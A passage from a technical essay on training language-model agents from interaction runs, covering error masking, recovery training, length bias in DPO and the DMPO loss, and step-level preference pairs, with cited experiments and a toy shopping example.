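Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, studied agents that work through a command line. Of the four models that supplied training runs, DeepSeek-V3.2 was the weakest at solving tasks itself, but the models trained on its runs performed best. Its runs were also the longest, so one explanation was that they contained more mistakes and recoveries to learn from.

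To test this, the researchers took 1,100 hard tasks and sampled five DeepSeek runs for each. They trained some student models on the shortest successful runs and others on the longest successful runs for the same tasks. They then tested the students on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and averaged three trials.

| | Shortest successes | Longest successes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean turns | 8.9 | 12.2 |
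| Mean turns with an error | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| 8-billion-parameter student | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| 32-billion-parameter student | 13.9% | 12.7% |

Students trained on the longer runs did slightly worse at both sizes, by about one task per trial. Errors made up about 30% of the turns in both sets, so the longer runs contained more mistakes mainly because they were longer. The result is a reason to doubt that extra recoveries help, but it doesn't isolate the harm of copying mistakes.

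Yang and colleagues also removed every run whose terminal output contained an error message, leaving 1,700 tasks shared by all four teachers. DeepSeek's runs still produced the best 32-billion-parameter student, at 19.1%, compared with 15.4%, 11.2% and 10.5% for the others. Recovery from visible errors therefore can't be the main reason its runs produced a better student. There was no set of the same size that included runs with errors, so we can't tell whether removing those runs helped or hurt.

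Yang and colleagues' explanation is that DeepSeek inspects files and checks results more often. When they prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to inspect the environment before acting, the score of the student trained on its runs rose from 15.4% to 19.5%. In another test, they left DeepSeek's inspection turns in the context but stopped training the student to produce them, and the student's score fell from 20.6% to 13.8%. Some of that drop may come from training on fewer turns. If this explanation is right, the most valuable part of run B is the check that revealed the wrong shirt.

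### Masking the mistake

Error-turn masking lets a model learn from a repair without copying the mistake, by masking only the wrong actions in a successful run. Ouyang and colleagues multiply each action's term in the imitation loss by a mask:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} m_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

The mask $m_t$ is 0 if the action caused an error or broke a rule of the task, and 1 otherwise. It was tested by training models on 1,200 successful runs from 12 tasks and evaluating them on 176 others. The masked and unmasked sets contained the same runs, and a third set contained expert runs without errors.

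| Model and training data | Accuracy (%) | Turns with an error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, before training | 31.8 | 45.8 |
| Error-free runs | 33.5 | 57.4 |
| Runs with repaired errors, unmasked | 37.5 | 36.9 |
| Runs with repaired errors, masked | 41.5 | 31.6 |
| 8 billion parameters, before training | 19.3 | 53.1 |
| Error-free runs | 35.2 | 57.8 |
| Runs with repaired errors, unmasked | 44.9 | 23.7 |
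| Runs with repaired errors, masked | 46.6 | 18.0 |

Masking lowered the error rate by more than five points for both models, which is good evidence that copying repaired mistakes makes an agent commit more of them. The accuracy gains are less certain because they amount to seven tasks for the smaller model and three for the larger.

A mask that relies on error messages would miss the polyester shirt. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) cover more cases in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* by having models judge each step of a desktop agent's runs. They train only on the steps judged correct and keep the rest as context. In robotics, *Skill-Space Shooting for Autonomous Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) excludes the mistakes from repaired runs for the same reason. *CLEANER* (2026) replaces a failed tool call with its corrected version, so that the run reads as if the agent had never erred. This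 keeps the context uncluttered but leaves no example of a recovery.

Masking the mistake in the chosen run of a preference pair isn't quite enough. If the developer masks the polyester step in run B, training on the pair with run D no longer directly raises the probability of that step. But it still lowers the probability of D's good step, opening the cotton listing, and in the toy model this alone raises the probability of the mistake from 0.20 to 0.23. The developer would have to mask D's good step as well.

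### The case for showing agents their mistakes

Discarding every run like B would remove the mistake from the chosen runs, but it would also remove the repair. Runs like A never have a wrong shirt in the cart, so an agent trained only on them gets no direct training in what to do about one. Training on Ouyang and colleagues' error-free set raised accuracy for both models but also raised the share of turns with an error, which is consistent with this concern. However, those runs also came from a different source, so the lack of errors in them may not explain the rise.

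Current agents are weak at recovering from mistakes. Bu and colleagues replayed a mistake from a failed desktop run, sometimes with several of the steps that followed it, and let another agent take over. OpenCUA-32B, an open computer-use model, finished 45.5% of tasks when it took over right after the mistake, but 25.9% when it took over five steps later. Repairing an older mistake is harder to learn, and a dataset of quick fixes won't teach it.

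Many of these failures are avoidable even after the mistake. *PivotOPD* (He, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studied 72 failed ALFWorld runs in which the agent took a step that moved it away from its goal. When replayed from that step without any changes, 8% of the runs succeeded. Correcting the mistake raised the success rate to 59%, and leaving the mistake in place but supplying the right action for the next two turns raised it to 58%.

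In one experiment, suppressing a mistake didn't teach the agent what to do instead. The experiment used distillation, which here trains the agent to match a copy of itself that has extra information. The median probability of the original mistakes fell from 0.999 to below 0.00001, but the probability of the right action stayed below 1% in every case.

He and colleagues therefore train prevention and recovery separately, using a stronger model to name the right action at the mistake and on the turns after it. On ALFWorld, a 1.7-billion-parameter agent reached 72.5% with prevention alone, 64.7% with recovery alone and 73.7% with both. Adding recovery raised overall success only slightly because an agent that makes fewer mistakes has less to repair. When they placed a larger agent right after the 72 mistakes, training on both raised its recovery rate by 26.9 points over prevention alone.

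Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ReTerm*, let a 9-billion-parameter agent fail at command-line tasks, saved the state of the machine, and had a stronger model finish the job from there. The agent then learned to imitate only the stronger model's continuation, with its own failed attempt as context. In the next stage, online reinforcement learning, the agent tried to recover from selected recent failures of its own. It made several attempts at each, and the usual outcome check scored them.

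On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the score rose from 20.2% to 25.8% after imitation. Reinforcement learning with recovery tasks reached 34.8%, compared with 28.0% for ordinary GRPO, a difference of about six tasks. For four of the five error types Xie and colleagues examined, the trained agent still recovered at most 32% of the time. During training, the agent also received a prompt stating that its previous attempt had failed, so it got less practice at noticing a problem by itself, which is what run B required.

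*Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) also builds recovery attempts from the agent's own tool errors, while *Agentic-DPO* inserts an artificial mistake and its correction before an expert step. All of these methods keep the mistake in the context without rewarding it, so showing agents their mistakes doesn't require rewarding all of run B.

### One pair for the mistake and one for the repair

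Two step-level pairs could teach both lessons. The probabilities again come from one update of the toy model.

| Context | Chosen action | Rejected action | Probability of chosen action before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search results on screen | Open the cotton listing | Add the polyester shirt | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Polyester shirt in the cart | Remove it | Check out | 0.50 | 0.73 |

Training on the first pair makes the mistake less likely. The second pair starts after the mistake and compares only what the agent does next, so it can reward the repair without rewarding the mistake. It also works even if the agent eventually repairs every mistake, because it doesn't depend on a difference in final outcomes. However, someone has to decide that the first action was worse.

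*EvoCUA* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of this idea with preference pairs. It trains agents to operate a desktop computer from screenshots. The method compares a failed run with a successful one on the same or an equivalent task, and looks for the first step where the actions differ although the computer is in an equivalent state. It then builds two preference pairs. In the first, the right action at that step is preferred to the mistake. In the second, which covers the next step, a response that notices the unexpected screen and plans a remedy is preferred to one that continues blindly.

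Training on these pairs with DPO raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the OSWorld desktop benchmark by 3.21 points and a 72-billion-parameter model's by 3.02. Xue and colleagues didn't test the two types of pair separately or compare them with whole-run pairs, so the result shows that the combination can work but not how much the repair pair contributes. They also report that copying successful runs without removing redundant steps makes a model so fragile that it can click the same place endlessly.

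None of these experiments compares training on whole-run pairs whose chosen runs contain repaired mistakes with training on pairs whose chosen runs don't. A direct test would make this comparison with the same tasks and rejected runs, then measure on new tasks how often the agent makes the mistake and how often it recovers when the mistake is inserted into its run. Success rates alone could fail to show the damage, because an agent that makes more mistakes but repairs them may succeed just as often.

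The two pairs may be easier to build from a successful run than from a failed one. In run B, the agent undoes its own mistake, so a developer could find it by searching for actions that the agent later reversed. This search would miss mistakes that the agent works around without undoing, and it would wrongly flag some sensible experiments, such as adding an item to see the delivery charge.

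## Run length as a hidden signal

In the shirt example, run C takes three actions, run D takes four and run A takes five. The outcome label doesn't record length, but length still affects what an agent learns from a whole-run pair. Successful and failed runs often differ in length, so length can predict the label. A longer run also adds more terms to the sum in the loss. Dividing by length can correct for the extra terms, but breaking the link between length and label requires different pairs.

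### Which runs are longer

Across all of an agent's runs, the failures are usually longer than the successes. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that the failed runs of three coding agents were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than their successful ones. In the 2,540 runs that *ReCast* (2026) collected from several models, failures averaged 25.9 steps and successes 17.2.

Failed runs are often longer than successful ones, partly because of the rule that ends a run. In ALFWorld, an agent that gets stuck often continues until it reaches the step limit. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (Zhang, Huangfu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two runs by the same agent on the same task. The successful run took 14 turns and 1,663 tokens, while the failed run used all 50 turns and 6,446 tokens. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) found that failed runs were longer on three of four tool-use benchmarks. The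 exception was BFCL, which ends an exchange as soon as the agent writes anything other than a tool call.

Hard tasks also take more steps and fail more often, so failures look longer than they would if all tasks were equally hard. Preference pairs remove this effect because both runs attempt the same task. In *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), coding agents' failures were 14.0% to 111.9% longer than their successes overall, depending on the agent. But when the study compared runs on the same task, using 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, the successful runs averaged about 10% more steps and were longer on 263 tasks. *Failure as a Process* (2026), which summarizes this work, adds that successful runs stood out by gathering context and validating the result.

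That comparison is between different agents, so it is closer to ETO's pairs of expert and agent runs than to pairs from a single agent. Careless successes can be short in either kind of pair. For example, the "minimal and unverified" runs in *AgentLens* passed in eight steps or fewer.

### Stopping early, skipping checks and padding

A small model shows how length differences affect an agent that decides for itself when to submit its work. Suppose it stops with probability $q$ at every step, and one adjustable score controls $q$. A run of $n$ steps contains $n-1$ decisions to continue and one to stop, so raising the run's probability pushes the score by $1 - nq$. For a whole-run pair, the push towards stopping is

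$$(1 - n_w q) - (1 - n_l q) = q\,(n_l - n_w)$$

multiplied by the pair's usual coefficient. If the rejected run is longer, the agent learns to stop sooner. If it hit the step limit, it never stopped at all, and the push increases by 1.

If $q$ starts at 0.05, the average run is 20 steps. With the same coefficient and step size as in the earlier toy model, one pair that prefers a 14-step success to a failure cut off at step 50 raises $q$ to 0.18 and shortens the average run to about six steps. If the pair instead prefers a 15-step success to a 5-step failure, $q$ falls to 0.039 and the average run grows to about 25 steps. A real agent can tell a finished task from an unfinished one, so its response should be less crude.

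With many fresh pairs from the agent's own runs, these pushes largely correct themselves. An agent that quits too soon produces short failures, so later pairs favour continuing. Filtering can weaken this correction. Discarding every truncated run, as MiroThinker does, removes the longest failures and leaves less evidence in the pairs against endless searching.

In other kinds of pairs, a short, careless success such as run C teaches the agent to skip checks, while a long expert run teaches it to check more but also to pad its runs.

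### How the sum rewards length

The DPO loss can also fall because of length alone. If training makes every token in both runs of the ALFWorld pair above about 1% less likely, the log-ratio is −16.6 for the success and −64.5 for the failure. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is 4.8 and the loss drops from 0.69 to about 0.008. The pair then contributes almost nothing to further training, even though the agent hasn't learned anything that separates the two runs.

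If the success had been the longer run, the same decline would have produced a margin of −4.8 and a loss of 4.8. Training would then push hard to make that long run more likely again.

Research on chat models identified this sensitivity first. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that DPO exploited length on two human-feedback datasets. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) argues that the summed log-ratio overestimates the reward gap when the chosen reply is longer and underestimates it when the chosen reply is shorter. This is correct if the tokens' log-ratios are mostly positive, but the bias reverses when likelihood displacement makes them negative, as in the example. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that DPO is most sensitive to pairs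 whose replies differ greatly in length.

### Deriving DMPO

The derivation of the whole-run loss treated a complete run as one reply. The normalizing term $Z(u)$ therefore depended only on the task, and it cancelled. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, start from single actions instead. For an agent in state $s$, which here means all the text so far, the ideal solution is

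$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(s,a)}{\beta}\right)$$

Solving for the reward and summing it over the steps leaves a term $\beta \log Z(s)$ for every state the run visits. Two runs visit different states, so these terms don't cancel.

This problem arises because the formula gives each action only its immediate reward. In Rafailov and colleagues' version, an action's log-ratio also includes the change in future prospects. In a deterministic environment, those changes add up to a value that depends only on the starting point, so it cancels between the two runs in a pair, whatever their lengths.

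Shi and colleagues solve the problem differently, by changing what the agent must keep close to the reference model. The usual penalty compares action probabilities. Theirs compares *occupancy measures*, which describe how often an agent reaches a state and takes a given action there:

$$d^{\pi}(s,a) = \frac{P_0(s,a) + \gamma P_1(s,a) + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} P_{T-1}(s,a)}{1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}}$$

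Here $P_t(s,a)$ is the probability that the agent reaches state $s$ at step $t$ and takes action $a$. The run has $T$ steps, numbered from zero, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives earlier visits more weight. Shi and colleagues borrow the idea from imitation learning, where it helps an agent that has strayed from the expert's path to return to familiar states. The ideal solution becomes

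$$d^{*}(s,a) = \frac{1}{Z}\, d^{\text{ref}}(s,a)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(s,a)}{\beta}\right)$$

All states and actions now share a single $Z$, but it still doesn't cancel when runs differ in length, because a run's discounted total contains $\beta \log Z$ multiplied by $1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}$. That factor equals $(1-\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)$, which for $\gamma = 0.9$ is 4.10 for five steps and 7.94 for fifteen. Shi and colleagues therefore divide each run's discounted reward by its own factor, which leaves one $\beta \log Z$ on each side, so the terms cancel. This compares the runs' average rewards instead of their totals.

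The last step turns occupancy measures back into action probabilities. A state contains the whole history, so an agent can reach it in only one way. Its probability is the product of all the action and reply probabilities so far, and the environment's replies cancel in the ratio to the reference model. The ratio at step $t$ then includes every action up to and including $t$. (The product printed in the paper omits action $t$ itself, but the final formula requires it.) An action at step $t$ thus counts again at every later step, and its total weight is

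$$\phi(t,T) = \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma^T}\sum_{k=t}^{T-1}\gamma^k = \frac{\gamma^{t}\,(1-\gamma^{T-t})}{1-\gamma^{T}}$$

The resulting loss, DMPO, is ordinary DPO with this weight on each step:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\sum_{t=0}^{T_w-1}\phi(t,T_w)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^w_t \mid s^w_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^w_t \mid s^w_t)} - \beta\sum_{t=0}^{T_l-1}\phi(t,T_l)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^l_t \mid s^l_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^l_t \mid s^l_t)}\right)$$

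Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this is an approximation. Each state contains the previous one, so an agent can't set the frequency of every state independently, and the ideal $d^*$ may be impossible to reach.

### What the weights do

The weights for $\gamma = 0.9$ show that DMPO reduces the influence of long runs without making all runs count equally.

| Steps in the run | Weight of first step | Weight of fifth step | Weight of last step | Total weight | Total in plain DPO |
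|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 2.79 | 5 |
| 15 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.03 | 6.11 | 15 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.0006 | 9.74 | 50 |

A 15-step run still has more than twice the total weight of a 5-step run. The total for a run of $T$ steps is $1/(1-\gamma) - T\gamma^T/(1-\gamma^T)$, which can't exceed 10 here. A smaller $\gamma$ makes the totals more equal, but only by giving most of the run very little weight. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the totals are 1.84 for five steps and 2.00 for fifteen. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the totals approach 3 and 8, which is almost as unequal as in plain DPO.

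Early steps always receive the most weight, whether or not they mattered. In run D, the search gets a weight of 1 and the mistaken purchase in grey gets 0.21. In run A, selecting blue gets 0.34.

*Beyond Resolution Rates* gives some support for this emphasis, since it found that a coding agent's opening steps strongly predicted its success. But the step that decides the outcome often comes later. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) examined 47 failed coding runs with a median length of 75 steps, and estimated the chance of success from different points in each. The decisive step came at a median of 28% of the way through, or about step 21 of a 75-step run, and only four runs lost the task within their first five steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$, DMPO puts about 89% of its weight on the first 21 steps of such a run, and step 22 gets only 11% of the first step's weight.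 With $\gamma = 0.99$, step 22 gets 64% of the first step's weight.

### DMPO's experiments

Shi and colleagues took their chosen and rejected runs from the same sources as ETO. In their *noisy* setting, the rejected runs contained repeated actions or meaningless words. In the *clean* setting, they removed such runs. The table gives average scores for Llama-2-7B-Chat over three seeds.

| Test | DPO, noisy | DMPO, noisy | ETO, clean | DMPO, clean |
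|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 0.641 | 0.666 | 0.698 | 0.701 |
| ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | 0.601 | 0.619 | 0.685 | 0.724 |
| ScienceWorld, unfamiliar tasks | 0.576 | 0.584 | 0.611 | 0.617 |

The choice of rejected runs affected scores more than the choice of loss function. Switching from noisy to clean rejected runs raised DMPO's scores by 3.3 to 10.5 points, while DMPO beat ETO by 0.3 to 3.9 points on clean runs.

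The noisy experiments also included ALFWorld and a second model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. DMPO scored higher in eight of ten comparisons, but the average gain over all ten was only 0.6 points. The largest difference favored DPO. On familiar ALFWorld tasks, Llama scored 0.433 with DMPO and 0.474 with DPO. DMPO also adds a setting to tune, $\gamma$, for which Shi and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.99.

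In a further test on ScienceWorld, Shi and colleagues sorted the noisy rejected runs into three groups by maximum length and trained on the same number of pairs from each. DPO's performance fell rapidly as the rejected runs got longer, while DMPO's held up. They attribute the difference to length normalization, but DMPO also gives very little weight to late steps, where a looping agent repeats itself. On WebShop, a small $\gamma$ worked best with noisy runs and a large one with clean runs, which suggests that much of DMPO's robustness to noisy runs comes from ignoring late steps. A comparison with a plain average over steps would separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't include one.

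### DiaTool-DPO

In some datasets, the task determines which run is longer. *DiaTool-DPO* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trains an assistant to ask for missing information before calling a tool, and to decline when it has no suitable tool. A dialogue that includes the necessary questions is always longer than one that skips them, and the averages are 4.1 and 2.8 turns. A correct refusal takes one turn, while the rejected dialogue, which calls a tool anyway, averages 2.3.

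Jung and colleagues argue that this imbalance inflates the reward gap for questions, making them an easy task from which the model learns less. They use a different step weight, $\phi(t,T) = (1-\gamma^{T-t})/(1-\gamma^T)$, and divide it by its sum over the run, $\psi(T)$, so that every run has a total weight of 1, although early turns still count most. They also subtract a fixed margin from the reward gap, so that training continues until the chosen dialogue has a larger lead.

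| Training | Asking for missing information | Declining when no tool fits |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.639 | 0.826 |
| Plain DPO | 0.806 | 0.870 |
| Step weights | 0.778 | 0.870 |
| Step weights divided by their sum | 0.833 | 0.870 |
| Step weights and margin | 0.778 | 0.913 |
| All three changes | 0.917 | 0.913 |

Dividing by the sum helped the assistant ask questions but had no effect on refusals. The evidence is weak because each figure comes from one training run. The question-asking scores are also multiples of 1/36, which suggests a test of 36 items. If so, dividing by the sum raised the score by two items without the margin and by five with it.

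The dataset also partly guards against length as a cue. When a request already contains everything the tool needs, the dialogue with the direct call is chosen and the one with extra questions is rejected. Across all pair types, the chosen dialogue is longer in about 62% of the 16,794 pairs, so an assistant that always preferred longer dialogues would often be wrong.

Comparing runs of different lengths position by position creates another problem. *Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) aligns two phone-agent runs step by step and fills the gaps with "no action" entries. Its preferences concern privacy, and it assumes both runs are workable. Weighting the steps relevant to privacy raised the compliance score from 31.9 with DPO to 38.9. Also ignoring positions where the chosen run has only a filler entry raised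 it to 46.2.

### Normalization in ordinary DPO

The simplest correction is to divide each run's summed log-ratio by its number of tokens. *Limite 1B* (2026) uses this version to train a small language model with $\beta = 5$. The larger $\beta$ compensates for an average being much smaller than a sum. If every token becomes 1% less likely, both averages are −0.01 and the margin correctly stays at zero.

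*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) compares DPO with and without length normalization on chat models. The paper's own method, also called SimPO, uses the average log-probability of a reply as its reward and needs no reference model. The comparison uses AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares replies with GPT-4 Turbo's and the score corrects for length. Normalization raised the win rate of a Mistral base model from 15.1% to 21.0%, but lowered that of an instruction-tuned Mistral model from 26.8% to 21.7%.

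They attribute the difference to the data. The base model's training pairs had a strong length bias, while the instruction-tuned model's chosen and rejected replies had similar lengths. They add that the reference model already offsets some length bias. Removing length normalization did much more damage without a reference model, lowering SimPO's win rate on the base model from 21.5% to 11.9%.

The two datasets also differed in where the replies came from. The instruction-tuned model learned from its own samples, while the base model learned from replies in an existing dataset. This difference may matter for agents, whose training pairs also come from different sources. But Meng and colleagues tested only chat, so their results don't show how large the effect would be for agents.

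### Rewarding short runs on purpose

Some developers want agents to use fewer steps because each step costs time and money. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *DEPO*, build on KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single runs marked desirable or undesirable instead of pairs. They add a bonus to the reward of each desirable run:

$$b = \frac{\alpha_1}{\text{average tokens per step}} + \frac{\alpha_2}{\text{number of steps}}$$

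The desirable runs were also chosen to have fewer than seven steps and the undesirable runs more than seven, so the number of steps alone predicts every label.

DEPO reduced steps relative to KTO in all four combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 26.9%, but it used fewer steps than imitation only on BabyAI, a grid-world benchmark, where it did so with both models. On WebShop, the Llama agent averaged 6.4 steps after imitation, 9.0 after KTO and 7.8 after DEPO, and the Qwen agent showed the same pattern. Both agents still used fewer tokens on WebShop after DEPO than after imitation because their steps were shorter.

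The bonus's contribution is doubtful. The bonus doesn't depend on the agent's weights, so it can only change how strongly a run affects training. With the Llama settings, a six-step run of about 130 tokens per step earns a bonus of 0.52, which initially lowers the run's coefficient in the published formula by about 0.3%. In the ablation, Llama's runs were longer with the step bonus alone than with KTO, at 9.3 steps versus 9.0 on WebShop and 12.5 versus 10.1 on BabyAI. Chen and colleagues report only one result per setting, so variation between training runs may explain much of the difference.

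For imitation training, Yang and colleagues' comparison of the shortest and longest successful runs found only a small difference in later success.

### Length in online reinforcement learning

Online methods such as GRPO use a different loss, so their results don't directly measure what happens in DPO. But these methods can have a similar length problem when they average over all tokens in a group of runs. In the ALFWorld example of a 14-turn success and a 50-turn failure, the failure receives 79.5% of the total weight.

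Zhang and colleagues correct this by counting each run once when calculating the group's average outcome and giving each run the same total weight in the update. On ALFWorld, the two changes together raised success from 73.4% to 82.8% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 74.2% to 81.2% for a 3-billion-parameter one. In two further runs of the larger model, the average rose from 70.3% to 86.3%. Correcting only the group average reduced the smaller model's success to 38.3%.

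On WebShop, where successful and failed runs have similar lengths, the success rate rose from 65.6% to 70.3% for the smaller model but fell from 64.8% to 57.0% for the larger one. This fits the idea that equal weighting helps mainly when length and outcome are strongly related. Zhang and colleagues also describe AsyncWebRL, which instead gives long failures more weight to encourage agents to finish sooner.

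*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) examines how this weighting affects particular actions. An agent often retries after a failed tool call, and retries are more common in runs that end in failure. Each retry makes the failed run longer and adds another tool call that training penalizes. In 73.6% of training batches, weighting runs by length turned the total credit for tool calls from positive to negative. As training continued, the agent called tools at about the same rate, but fewer calls ran successfully, so training appears to have damaged the quality of its tool use.

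### What normalization can and cannot fix

Length normalization can stop a uniform change in token probabilities from looking like a preference for one run. It can also keep a 50-step failure from outweighing a 14-step success merely because it has more steps. It matters most when the runs in a pair differ greatly in length for reasons unrelated to quality.

The cost is clearest for pairs drawn from the agent's own runs. There, the plain sum already gives an average first update that follows the success rate. Dividing each run by its length $n$ changes the effective reward to

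$$f(e) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{p\,n} & \text{if the run succeeds} \\[2ex] -\dfrac{1}{(1-p)\,n} & \text{if it fails} \end{cases}$$

where $p$ is again the success rate. If $p$ is 0.5, a 5-step success earns 0.4 and a 15-step success earns 0.13. A 5-step failure costs 0.4, but a 50-step failure costs only 0.04. Normalization therefore favours short successes and long failures, which could encourage an agent that expects to fail to keep going.

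Averaging over steps also interferes with the cancellation of shared steps. If runs A and D open with the same three steps, plain DPO leaves those steps unchanged. With a simple average, each shared step has a weight of 1/5 in run A and 1/4 in run D, so training pushes all three down even though they were sound.

Normalization doesn't remove a relationship between length and outcome from the data. In the stopping model, when both runs end by choice, a simple average over steps changes the push towards stopping from $q(n_l - n_w)$ to $1/n_w - 1/n_l$. Both expressions have the same sign, so a shorter chosen run still trains the agent to stop sooner. Normalization also treats an extra step the same whether it was a useful check or an unnecessary click.

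A developer can address this more directly by changing the pairs, either matching successes and failures of similar length or including both pairs in which the longer run is better and pairs in which it is worse. Before training, the developer can gauge how serious the problem is by calculating the share of pairs in which the chosen run is longer. If that share is close to 0% or 100%, an agent can satisfy most of the labels by learning about length alone.

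## Pairs that compare single steps

Matching run lengths removes one misleading cue, but every step still gets the same success or failure label. A step-level pair instead compares two actions at one point in a run, so its label applies only to that choice.

### The loss for one decision

Let $a^w$ be the preferred action after history $h$, and $a^l$ the rejected one. The loss is ordinary DPO with the history in place of the prompt:

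$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(h,a^w,a^l)} \log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^w \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^w \mid h)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^l \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^l \mid h)} \right)$$

The earlier steps serve only as context, so training neither rewards nor penalizes them.

Run D's mistake came when the listing was open and grey was selected. A step-level pair at that point marks selecting blue as better than buying. In the toy model, one update on this pair raises the probability of selecting blue from 0.30 to 0.52, the same increase as with the whole-run pair of A and D. But when the runs' openings differed, the whole-run pair also made D's sensible fabric check less likely, while the step-level pair does not change the probability of that check.

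The size of the update also depends only on this decision, so odd phrases elsewhere in the run can't stop the model from learning from the pair. Phrases in the two actions still can, since each action includes the agent's reasoning. Likelihood displacement also remains a risk if the two actions share most of their wording.

The mathematics is also simpler, because two actions after the same history share one normalizing term, $Z(h)$, which cancels. The step-level loss therefore doesn't need the change of objective that Shi and colleagues made for whole runs. This works only if the preference reflects everything the action contributes, including its later effects. *GPO* (2025) states this condition precisely. If both actions come from the reference model and the one with the higher advantage is always preferred, step-level DPO corresponds to reinforcement learning that weights actions by their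 advantage.

The result therefore depends on who or what ranks the two actions. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes labels that estimate a step's expected contribution to the final answer from labels that state whether the step itself is correct. If the agent always repairs a mistake like the one in run B, only a correctness label can flag it. Step-level pairs reduce noise with either kind of label, but they reveal repaired mistakes only if the label uses evidence other than the outcome.

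The basic loss also does not account for how much a decision matters. A choice between success rates of 95% and 0% starts with the same coefficient as a choice between 51% and 49%. *CPL* (2024) addresses this by adding advantage estimates to the loss, because the difference in advantage varies greatly from pair to pair.

### The next action or everything after it

Researchers use the name "step-level" for two different losses. The loss above compares only the next actions. Other methods let both branches continue to the end and compare everything from the branching step $t$ onwards, so each side of the loss contains a sum:

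$$\sum_{j \ge t} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_j \mid h_j)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_j \mid h_j)}$$

*Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025, presented at ICLR 2026) uses this version. At each step of an expert run, the agent takes over and finishes the task. The rest of the expert's run becomes the chosen continuation, and the agent's attempt becomes the rejected one.

Suppose the agent takes over from run A at the search results. It opens another suitable cotton listing, checks the fabric and price, and buys the shirt in grey. The rejected continuation has three actions, two of which are sound, and all three get a coefficient of −0.05. This is the same problem as labeling a whole run, but it starts at the search results. In a 60-step run, a branch at step 10 leaves 51 steps sharing one label, while a branch at step 55 leaves six. The two continuations can also differ in length,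 so the length effects return.

Branching at every step also gives the expert's steps unequal weight. Run A's search appears in one pair, its second step in two, and its purchase in all five. Late steps therefore get the most weight, whereas Shi and colleagues' loss gives the most to early steps, and neither weighting depends on which steps mattered.

Dropping the later steps from the loss doesn't distort the credit for the branching action. If both continuations are fresh samples from the agent, one successful and one failed, the derivation for whole runs applies from $h$ onwards, with the chance of success at $h$ in place of $p$. The average first push on the branching action is therefore proportional to its advantage, whether or not the loss includes the later steps. Including them adds noise, but it also trains the agent on those steps.

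Some methods use segments longer than one step but shorter than a whole run. *Skill or Skip?* (2026) forks a run where the agent decides whether to use a stored skill, ranks the two continuations by outcome and efficiency, and trains only on the first $n$ turns after the fork. *DynSess* (2026), on role-playing dialogue, compares segments of several turns after a shared history, on the grounds that single-turn pairs miss long-term behaviour. Training on a short segment penalizes fewer sound steps, but the segment may end before the turn that determined the outcome.

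### A judge who finds the first error

Step-DPO, a 2024 method for mathematics, applies the next-action loss to the first wrong step in a solution. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) explains that each pair starts from a problem and the correct steps so far, with a correct next step as the chosen item and the first wrong step as the rejected one. The method needs flawed solutions and a person or model that can judge their steps, and it produces one pair from each solution.

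In run D, the judge would accept the search, the listing and the fabric check, but would flag the purchase of the item in grey. A newly sampled action that selects blue could then serve as the chosen step in the pair.

A judge who only compares two candidates has a fairly easy job. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) points out that training with the same loss requires the correct order of two steps that follow the same history, but not an accurate estimate of either step's chance of success. A judge who is too harsh on both steps can still rank them correctly.

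Finding the first error is harder, because the judge must accept every correct step before it. The table shows the chance of reaching the real error without a false alarm, assuming false alarms are independent.

| Sound steps wrongly flagged | First error at step 5 | At step 20 | At step 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 83% | 55% |
| 2% | 92% | 68% | 30% |
| 5% | 81% | 38% | 5% |

A judge reliable enough for a short proof may be unreliable on a long agent run. Each false alarm marks a good step as rejected and leaves the real mistake without a pair.

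The first error may also be the wrong one to correct. In a mathematical solution, later steps usually build on the first mistake, but an agent can undo a mistake and then fail for another reason. If it adds the polyester shirt, removes it and later buys the cotton shirt in grey, training on the first-error pair discourages a harmless step and doesn't correct the choice of colour.

*CPL* accepts that first-error pairs may give more accurate preferences, but objects that they explore too little of the space of possible solutions.

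### An expert's action against the agent's own

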